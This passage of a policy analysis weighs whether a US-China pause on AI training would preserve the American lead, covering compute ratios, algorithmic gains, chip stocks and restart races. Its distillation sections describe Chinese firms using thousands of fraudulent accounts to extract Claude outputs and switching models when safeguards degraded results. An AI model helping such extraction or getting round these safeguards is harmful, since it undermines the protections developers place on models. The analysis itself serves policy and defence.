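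Whether a constant ratio of effective compute matters depends on what people use the models for. Pilz and colleagues note that followers catch up wherever performance has a ceiling, as with software that recognises handwritten digits. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that, on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually converges with one whose budget keeps growing. On measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last forever.

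Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a follower with a ninth of the leader's effective compute would make about 1.4 times as many errors. When the leader gets 10 percent of questions wrong, the follower gets 14 percent wrong, which is a visible difference. When better methods have cut the leader's errors to 1 percent, the follower's are down to 1.4 percent, and the two models look almost equal on a test. But on a job with 100 steps that must all be right, the leader's model succeeds 37 percent of the time and the follower's 24 percent. During a long freeze, China could therefore appear to have caught up on published benchmarks while American models remained much better at long, unsupervised work.

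### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from the most important inventions depends on how much compute is used, whereas the examples so far have assumed that a new method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

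Extending these trends to the large models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, accounted for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both changes helped large runs more than small ones. For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law.

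If the next major invention's advantage also grows with compute, a freeze in place would favour the leader even when both countries have the invention. If that advantage grew as fast as the transformer's did in the small experiments, a laboratory with nine times the compute would get about 2.5 times as large an efficiency gain. Measured by the compute the old method would need to match each laboratory's results, the gap would widen from 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1. A common ceiling would remove this extra advantage once the follower could train at the same scale.

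A compute limit would probably also slow algorithmic progress in both countries. Part of the past decade's efficiency growth came from using the same few inventions in ever larger training runs, and that part would stop. Researchers might miss some useful methods that look unimpressive in small tests.

This qualifies Barnett's result without contradicting it. The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its benefit came later, in runs thousands of times larger than the original experiments. Under a low cap, researchers could make a similar discovery but be unable to get most of its value, or perhaps even to recognise it.

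The evidence for scale-dependence is only suggestive. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to large models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily. A freeze would slow progress less if data continued to produce most of the gains.

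### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, which gives the leader another way to use its chips to develop better methods. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large investors could raise their own efficiency by using more, and more capable, automated researchers. AI already seems to be making programmers more productive. A July 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* studied contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which they added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in a year.

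A cap on the size of training runs would not reduce the chips available for research on algorithms. Parrack estimates that American methods improve 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, so if Chinese methods become three times as efficient each year, American methods become about eight times as efficient. If both countries trained at the same capped scale and neither copied the other, the American laboratory would have 2.7 times as much effective compute as the Chinese one after one year. In a little over two years, it would have rebuilt a ninefold advantage through research alone.

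The leader could also use spare chips to run its models for longer on each problem. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that compute used to run a model can replace compute used to train it, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. If that held over a wide enough range, a country with nine times the chips could get the effect of a training run nine times larger on the problems it cared about most, without breaking a limit on training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make models about three times cheaper to run each year, which would let both countries do more with the same chips.

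Automated research also has limits. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of training compute would hold it back, because some methods can be shown to work only at scale. In another report on Epoch AI's list, Phil Trammell argues that millions of AI researchers would struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Data may be less of an obstacle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that shortages will slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it, and Patel and Han report a suggestion that automated researchers could improve training data by testing many versions. These limits would reduce the American advantage in research speed but probably not remove it, because they would affect Chinese laboratories too.

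An agreement could also cap research compute, and the form of the cap would matter as much as it does for training runs. A proportional cut would preserve the American advantage in research speed. An equal absolute limit would remove it, leaving the two countries to compete on researchers, data and existing methods. Beijing therefore has good reason to insist on an equal limit, though it would be hard to enforce because the same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and run AI systems that do research overnight.

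## Distillation, published research and stolen models

A Chinese laboratory without the chips to test many ideas can still learn from ideas that American laboratories have tested. It can train on the outputs of American models, read what Americans publish, hire people who have worked in American laboratories, or steal the models. A pause that limited only the size of training runs would not prevent any of this.

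### How distillation works and where it stops

A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model (the teacher) many tasks, saves its answers, and adjusts a weaker one (the student) so that the tokens in those answers become more probable. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to work through problems in a similar way. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so that training favours the better ones.

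Distillation takes few resources because the student learns an approach the teacher has already found instead of finding one by trial and error. It works best for skills that show up fully in the text of an answer, such as programming, using software tools and reasoning step by step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the gains in these areas as significant, even with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies have collected. Anthropic also found that a student can pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from answers that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over.

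In distillation, the student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, and it learns few facts that nobody asked the teacher about. The student's developer gets the teacher's answers but not the data and methods that produced the teacher, so it doesn't learn from distillation how to build the next frontier model.

Copying alone also has an upper limit. The student model is trained to match the teacher, so a perfect match would reproduce the teacher's mistakes too. As the student improves, it learns something new from fewer of the teacher's answers, and its progress slows near the teacher's level.

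A developer can get a little past that limit by choosing which answers to copy. Suppose a teacher model solves a type of programming problem in half of its attempts. In four independent attempts, it has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a computer can check which solutions work. A student model trained only on the correct solutions could become more reliable than its teacher, but it would have no correct solutions to learn from for problems the teacher never solves. A developer can also combine teachers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used another American company's model to solve security problems and one of Anthropic's models to grade the solutions.

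### What American companies disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distil OpenAI's models.

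In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published counts for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
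| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

At its July rate, DeepSeek exceeded its entire February count of exchanges with Claude about every four hours. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot had presented Claude's replies to customers as its own model's. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts are therefore a better measure of how heavily Chinese companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it.

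The US government made broader accusations on September 8. According to Caixin Global (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and judged that Beijing was probably aware of what they were doing. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek's R1 relied on distilled data, which would mean the model didn't deserve its reputation for needing very little compute. They also alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic, by contrast, said the campaigns it had traced targeted its Opus models.

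OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, thought it too early to tell whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On September 30 the company accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### The replies, and who gains from the accusation

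In a statement on K3, China's commerce ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese embassy in Washington had responded to similar accusations earlier by saying that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports.

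Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times asked about the June accusation. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven companies.

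Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in their accusations, because they sell access to closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic also supports export controls, and it argued in February that, because of distillation, rapid Chinese progress doesn't prove that the controls have failed. The September advisory is not fully independent of the two companies, since Caixin Global describes them as the investigation's main champions.

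Some American companies have the opposite interest. In July Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. Meta then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and openly described how it had used distillation to train the model. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

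That settlement weakens Anthropic's moral case but has no bearing on whether its counts are right. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't inspect the account records that make up most of the evidence. Caixin Global quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who thinks American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The campaigns probably happened, since several companies and three government agencies describe similar activity, but accepting the exact numbers requires trusting Anthropic.

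### How much of China's progress copying explains

The three agencies called distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the campaigns were serious, but that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain how Chinese companies stay close (Chan 2026). His other explanations include more efficient methods, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft by distillation "part of the reason" for China's speed.

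EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters across China's AI sector. In July, Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) cited researchers who saw no evidence that K3 was a copy, some of whom pointed to its technical innovations. That was before the September disclosures, but a company can distil and innovate at the same time.

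Anthropic warned in September that the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled that of Claude Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic does not offer to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos, so Z.ai seems to have reached a similar level on this one skill without copying Mythos. Z.ai may have learned from the other American company's model, whose abilities may have been similar, or made much of the progress itself.

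A direct measurement of distillation's effect would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the distilled data and one without. No one has published such a comparison, but distillation appears to help substantially with programming and reasoning, and seems a poor explanation for new model designs. Gan's figure of about 80 percent for all forms of diffusion is possible but near the top of the plausible range.

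The higher the true figure, the longer the American lead would last if only American companies halted, and the faster it would shrink in a joint pause that allowed copying.

### Distillation during a pause

A limit on compute might not catch even the largest distillation campaign. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba contains 2,000 tokens, and the student model uses 30 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through that text would need about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty bans further training of an existing model only above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would also have to ask where a company got its training data.

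Distilled data would also keep its value for longer during a pause. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In a pause, the best teacher model available on the first day would still be the best a year later, and a company could keep collecting its answers.

American companies could use the same time to improve their defences. Anthropic now hides more of its models' reasoning and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. Z.ai stopped trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills because the safeguards made the results worse. But it switched to an older Claude model and the other American company's best model, so when only one company is careful, the copying mostly moves elsewhere.

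The surest protection against distillation is to withhold the strongest models from the public, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. Distillers can only copy models they can query, so they would be limited to the weaker models that companies had released. If the best unreleased American model were three months ahead of the best released one, distillation alone would leave roughly three months of the lead in place. Withholding a model would cost a company revenue, however, and the loss would grow the longer the pause lasted.

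### What the two countries learn from each other openly

A leader can lose its position by publishing its research. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, overtook Google using the transformer, which Google had published in 2017.

A company can also help its rivals without publishing its methods. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release showed that letting a model reason for longer worked at scale. Other companies then knew what to aim for, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the leader speeds up, it often speeds up its rivals too. A pause would end these signals, because nobody would release a model that proved a new approach at the frontier.

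Some American companies still release their models' weights, though the best American models are mostly closed. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Muse Glimmer shows that Meta had not given up open release by August 2026.

Chinese companies publish more of their best work than American ones do, so American companies also learn a good deal from them. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it. Chan's examples of Chinese innovation include DeepSeek's more efficient version of attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Z.ai has also adopted it. Moonshot has published a related design that handles up to a million tokens at once with much less compute and memory.

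Chinese models also spread as products. On Hugging Face, total downloads of Chinese models have passed those of American ones, and Airbnb's customer-service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. So Chinese methods now reach the United States mostly through open release, while much of what China gets from the United States is obtained against the owners' wishes.

This openness may not last. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. If that continued during a pause, along with distillation and theft, the exchange would become much more one-sided in China's favour.

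A pause on training would not by itself stop researchers from publishing. Published papers would not necessarily change who is ahead, because the United States would keep its advantage in chips. But if an American company released the weights of a frontier model during a pause, every Chinese laboratory could have an equal model the same day without breaking any limit on training. An agreement meant to preserve the capability gap would have to forbid such releases, while one that accepts parity, such as Plan A, could allow them.

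AI advances also spread through people. Arbel and Tokson list hiring rivals' researchers as one way this happens, and some cases involve alleged theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Engineers could still change jobs during a halt to training, and more might do so if laboratories cut staff.

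### Theft and the security of the laboratories

Theft of a model's weights is rarer than distillation, as far as anyone knows, but it would do far more damage to the American lead. The thief gets all of the model's abilities, even if its owner has never released it, and needs only enough chips to run it. The capability lag falls to zero and, in a pause, stays there until the pause ends. Beijing would therefore have more reason to attempt a theft, and to assign its best people to it, during a pause than during a race.

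Drawing on a 2024 RAND study of how to secure model weights, Parrack warns that the laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state and would probably need help to do so. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson likewise wrote that American companies' defences were often inadequate against skilled state hackers, partly because of the pressure to move fast. They cite at least one known breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, and they think others may have gone unnoticed.

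Mahmood, who submitted testimony for the same hearing as Chan, expects the methods of copying American AI to escalate and eventually receive substantial support from China's security services. If that happens, current distillation campaigns would be a poor guide to what a determined government could do during a pause.

A pause gives both attackers and defenders more time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a successful theft starts at 2 percent a month. The table compares a pause in which security stays the same with one in which better security halves the monthly risk every six months.

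| Length of pause | Chance of at least one theft, security unchanged | Chance if the monthly risk halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| 12 months | 22 percent | 17 percent |
| 24 months | 38 percent | 20 percent |
| 36 months | 52 percent | 21 percent |

If security doesn't improve, the United States is more likely than not to lose its lead in models by the end of a long pause. If security improves steadily, most of the risk falls in the first year, and a longer pause adds little to it. The best time to strengthen security is therefore before the pause begins.

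Parrack's argument that slower development would protect the lead depends on companies spending the extra time on security. A pause would relieve the pressure that Arbel and Tokson blame, but would not by itself make companies do the work. An agreement could require it. Verification could make securing the weights harder, because a treaty that put foreign inspectors in American data centres would bring them closer to the machines that hold the weights. Inspectors can check how many chips a training run uses without seeing the model, and the rules would need to separate access to chip counts from access to the model.

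### What a follower can gain from a fixed target

A pause would stop the leader's models from improving, which would make them easier to catch up with. Distillation can bring a follower close to the best model it can query, and theft can give it the best model in existence, but copying alone cannot put China ahead.

A follower could get around this limit in two ways, both of which require it to do some research. A laboratory that stole an American model could add its own methods to it. Chinese techniques for running models cheaply, applied to the best American weights, might produce something slightly better than either country had before.

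The second is to use American models as researchers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba not only trained on Claude's answers but also used Claude to help build its training systems and work on new model designs. This speeds up a company's own discoveries, which can take its models beyond the level of the American model. Chinese laboratories could keep doing this during a pause if American companies still sold access. With a stolen model, they could do it on their own chips, where no American company would notice. If the pause agreement allowed automated research, American laboratories would gain more from it because they have far more chips. If the agreement banned such research and only China cheated, China would gain the advantage.

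Chips are much harder to copy than models. Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage rests on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. A Chinese laboratory that obtained the best American model would gain no additional chips to run it on.

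## Chips accumulated during a pause and the race when it ends

Unless an agreement to pause training also limited chip production, both countries would keep adding chips, and laboratories would restart with far more hardware than they had when they stopped. Researchers call this build-up a compute overhang. The AI Futures Project and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both count it among the dangers of a pause, as Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

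### How fast the stocks are growing

Analysts usually measure chip stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold. Growth may recently have slowed further, or there may only have been a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock has grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

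The American stock of AI chips has probably grown a little faster than the world's. Epoch AI reports that five American companies held 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China by export or smuggling. That would widen the existing 9 to 1 American lead in computing power, so without foreign chips China would fall further behind each year.

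### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest AI chip supplier, to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's output should equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. In congressional testimony, Feith cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American output.

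Memory is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei Ascend chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

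Forecasts for later years therefore vary with the supply of memory:

- With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.
- If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make about 11 million.
- If Chinese memory makers expanded very quickly, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

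Factory capacity for the processors themselves is a looser limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's Ascend processors needed at most 20,000 wafers a month.

But SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier does. CSIS reported that Huawei was aiming to produce chips in volume with its own extreme ultraviolet machines by 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have such machines until after 2030.

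Huawei has moved up its next chips and now plans to release one version of the Ascend 960 in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The training version will arrive three quarters early, but Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up, writes Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Better designs will help Huawei only to the extent that it can get memory for the chips.

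### What China already has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public count of China's chip stock, puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million worldwide. A second estimate, based on how much compute China's models would need, was nearly the same.

| Source of chips | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
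| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Smuggling and foreign rental cause most of the uncertainty. If the United States could use every chip not counted in the Chinese total, its advantage would be about 6 to 1, with a range from 3 to 1 up to 10 to 1. Excluding rented chips from the Chinese total raises the best estimate to 10 to 1. Parrack's estimate of 9 to 1 is therefore a reasonable starting point for chips on Chinese soil, but it is high if Chinese companies could keep renting abroad.

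### Three years from a ratio of 9 to 1

Suppose a pause begins with 18 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China. If the American stock doubles every nine months, it grows sixteenfold in three years, to 288 million. The table shows how the result depends on China's growth.

| China's stock doubles every | Growth in three years | H100-equivalents China must add | Ratio after three years |
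|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35-fold | 69 million | 4 to 1 |
| 9 months | 16-fold | 30 million | 9 to 1 |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 14 million | 18 to 1 |
| 18 months | 4-fold | 6 million | 36 to 1 |

If the American and Chinese chip stocks both double every nine months, the ratio stays at 9 to 1, but the absolute gap grows sixteenfold in three years, from 16 million to 256 million. If China's stock doubles every seven months instead, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1 over the same period, but the gap still grows nearly fourteenfold. At those rates, China would need more than eight years to catch up.

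Chinese factories could not support the seven-month rate in the next three years. Adding 69 million H100-equivalents would take about four times the most optimistic forecast of Huawei's annual output for 2030. Even keeping the ratio at 9 to 1 would require 30 million, most of which would have to come from abroad. The bottom row's figure of about 2 million a year is closer to what China could make itself, but it is still more than twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. On present evidence, a three-year pause would widen the American advantage in chips if American companies kept buying them.

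Chips bought at the start of a three-year pause would still be useful at the end, since laboratories have used earlier generations for frontier training for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress. Old chips would also make up only a small share of a fast-growing stock. After four doublings, 94 percent of the American stock would date from the pause, compared with three quarters of China's if it doubled only twice.

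A longer pause could end differently. By 2030 China should have much more memory, and Huawei plans its first Ascend chip with processor circuits stacked in layers, which would partly make up for its older lithography. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then it may have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography while American companies run short of electricity. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warned that permits and energy could hold back American data centres. A halt of a few years and one that lasts decades, as MIRI's might, therefore need separate forecasts.

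### Whether American companies would keep buying

American companies buy chips because they expect to profit from them. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years. Part of the American spending is a bet on better models, and a pause would delay the return on that bet.

A pause would also free many chips that companies already own. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make its models more capable. If it moved all of that to serving customers, it would nearly triple the compute it uses to serve them without buying more chips. At recent growth rates, that increase equals about 13 months of new chips, so orders could fall sharply in the first year even if customers' demand kept growing.

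Demand for chips would probably recover. In May 2026 factories could not make chips fast enough to meet demand, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would keep current AI applications available, so companies would still need chips to run them. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, which suggests that demand could grow for years without better ones. However, it also says a negotiated slowdown would relieve companies of the rising cost of racing.

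Chinese investment depends less on private profit than American investment does. Since 2022 the government has been linking data centres into a national computing network, and CSIS describes a party commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang that directs technology policy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that Chinese suppliers also have a protected home market. But Beijing cannot quickly overcome a shortage of memory and lithography machines by spending more. A pause would therefore probably slow American chip purchases more than Chinese production.

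Only a severe slowdown in American chip purchases would reverse the result. If American companies bought nothing for a year and then returned to doubling their stock every nine months, it would still grow more than sixfold in three years. If China's stock doubled every 18 months, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would rise to about 14 to 1. If China's doubled every 12 months, the ratio would fall to about 7 to 1. If American companies bought no chips for all three years and China's stock quadrupled, the ratio would fall to little more than 2 to 1.

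### What happens when training resumes

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers much the same 18 months of development as Gan's model of catch-up time, but for a single laboratory. Compute again doubles every six months, even while the laboratory pauses.

When a laboratory resumes after a pause, it has the same AI model but more chips, so it takes less time to reach each later milestone than it would have without the pause. A leader that waits can therefore still finish first in Gan's other model. After a one-year pause, a laboratory in this scenario has four times as much compute and does research twice as fast. It then finishes in 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the finish by only about five months.

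Gan's six-month doubling time comes from past growth in the compute used to train models, which was faster than recent growth in chips. The table applies Gan's equations to both rates, assuming that development without a pause takes 18 months in each case.

| Length of pause | Months from restart to finish, compute doubling every 6 months | Months from restart to finish, compute doubling every 9 months |
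|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| 1 year | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 5.8 |

A longer pause therefore leaves governments less time to react after it ends. At the slower growth rate, a three-year pause would compress a year and a half of development into less than six months.

Gan finds that this sprint isn't always more dangerous. Running a powerful model adds danger every month, and each step to a stronger model adds more, however quickly the laboratory takes it. A faster laboratory spends less time with each dangerous model, so a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory then has to wait with a model that is already dangerous.

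These results assume that taking a step twice as fast makes it no more dangerous. That is doubtful if people need time to test each model before building the next, and people worry about an overhang because they think faster steps could be more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

### Which country would sprint better

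With more chips, an American laboratory would probably finish first, but its lead in months could be smaller than it would have been without the pause. Suppose copying has closed the gap in models by the time a three-year pause ends, and each country then continues alone. Suppose also that an American laboratory had 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival before the pause, and that this ratio changes in proportion to the ratio of the two countries' total compute. If American compute doubles every nine months, the American laboratory finishes in about 6 months by Gan's equations.

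| China's stock doubles every | National ratio at the restart | Months for the Chinese laboratory to finish | American margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 to 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 months | 9 to 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 months | 18 to 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 18 months | 36 to 1 | 20 | 14 |

If the two laboratories had started level without a pause, the American one would have taken 18 months and the Chinese one 27, a margin of nine months. Even when the chip ratio stays at 9 to 1, the pause cuts that margin to four months because both laboratories move faster. The United States keeps or extends its margin only if China's chip stock grows considerably more slowly than America's.

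China could improve its position by pooling its chips. In the AI Futures Project scenario, a single national project holds two thirds of China's compute. If the leading American company held a fifth of the American stock, about Google's share in 2024, a national American lead of 9 to 1 would give that company only 2.7 times as much compute as the Chinese project. With a lead of 4 to 1 the two would be nearly equal, and with a lead of 36 to 1 the company would have about 11 times as much.

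Chip counts probably overstate how quickly China could restart. Half of this year's Ascends have slow memory, and Huawei designed them for running models rather than training them. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

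A long pause would give Huawei time to fix its software, but it would forbid very large training runs, the practice Huawei needs most. Engineers find many faults only in runs of that size. Serving customers would make Ascend chips better at running models, but not necessarily at training them.

A country that stored chips during a pause without also building data centres for them would be slow to restart. One of Huawei's data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), each of its buildings has taken about two years to go from the start of shell construction to full operation, and the site should grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028.

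By the end of a long pause, American AI companies would be using their chips to serve paying customers, and a company that wanted half of its chips back for research would have to cut services or break contracts. The Chinese government could more easily order companies to hand over chips. That might save China weeks or months, which would matter if the American margin were one month but not if it were fourteen.

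### Gradual restarts and limits on chip production

Negotiators could prevent the sprint by limiting how much compute laboratories use for research after the pause. Gan shows that a laboratory with more chips can follow its original schedule exactly by giving research a smaller share of them. If its compute doubles every six months during a one-year pause, the laboratory needs one eighth of its compute for research instead of half. If its compute doubles every nine months during a three-year pause, it needs about 3 percent. The rest could go to customers or safety research.

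If both countries' chip stocks doubled every nine months and both followed this rule, development would take 18 months in the United States and 27 in China, the same as without the pause, and the American lead would return to nine months. A gradual restart that cuts each laboratory's share in proportion therefore helps the leader, while a single absolute limit on research compute, raised in steps, would let Chinese and American laboratories proceed at the same pace.

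Either rule would be hard to enforce, because a laboratory could finish in 6 months instead of 18 by breaking it. Inspectors would need to watch how companies used chips that were already running. Gan notes that inspectors can tell training from serving customers, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research.

A limit on chip production would reduce the overhang directly. If neither country added chips during the pause, the ratio would stay at 9 to 1 and development after the restart would take the full 18 months. The United States would give up much more by agreeing, since its stock would otherwise grow sixteenfold while China's might only quadruple. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to want a production freeze during a three-year pause, though Washington might want one too if the pause lasted well into the 2030s, when Chinese output could be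 much larger.

Inspectors could monitor production fairly easily today, because advanced chips pass through only a few companies, as Continuations points out. Monitoring would become harder as China built its own supply chain, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is already building its own factories. If a freeze stopped chipmakers from expanding, they would need years to add capacity after the pause, so the United States and China would restart with roughly the chips they had when they stopped.

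## How export controls change the answer

China can't make enough advanced AI chips to keep pace with American purchases, so its position at the end of a pause would depend on how many it could get from abroad. That number depends largely on export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking machines.

### The rules in December 2026

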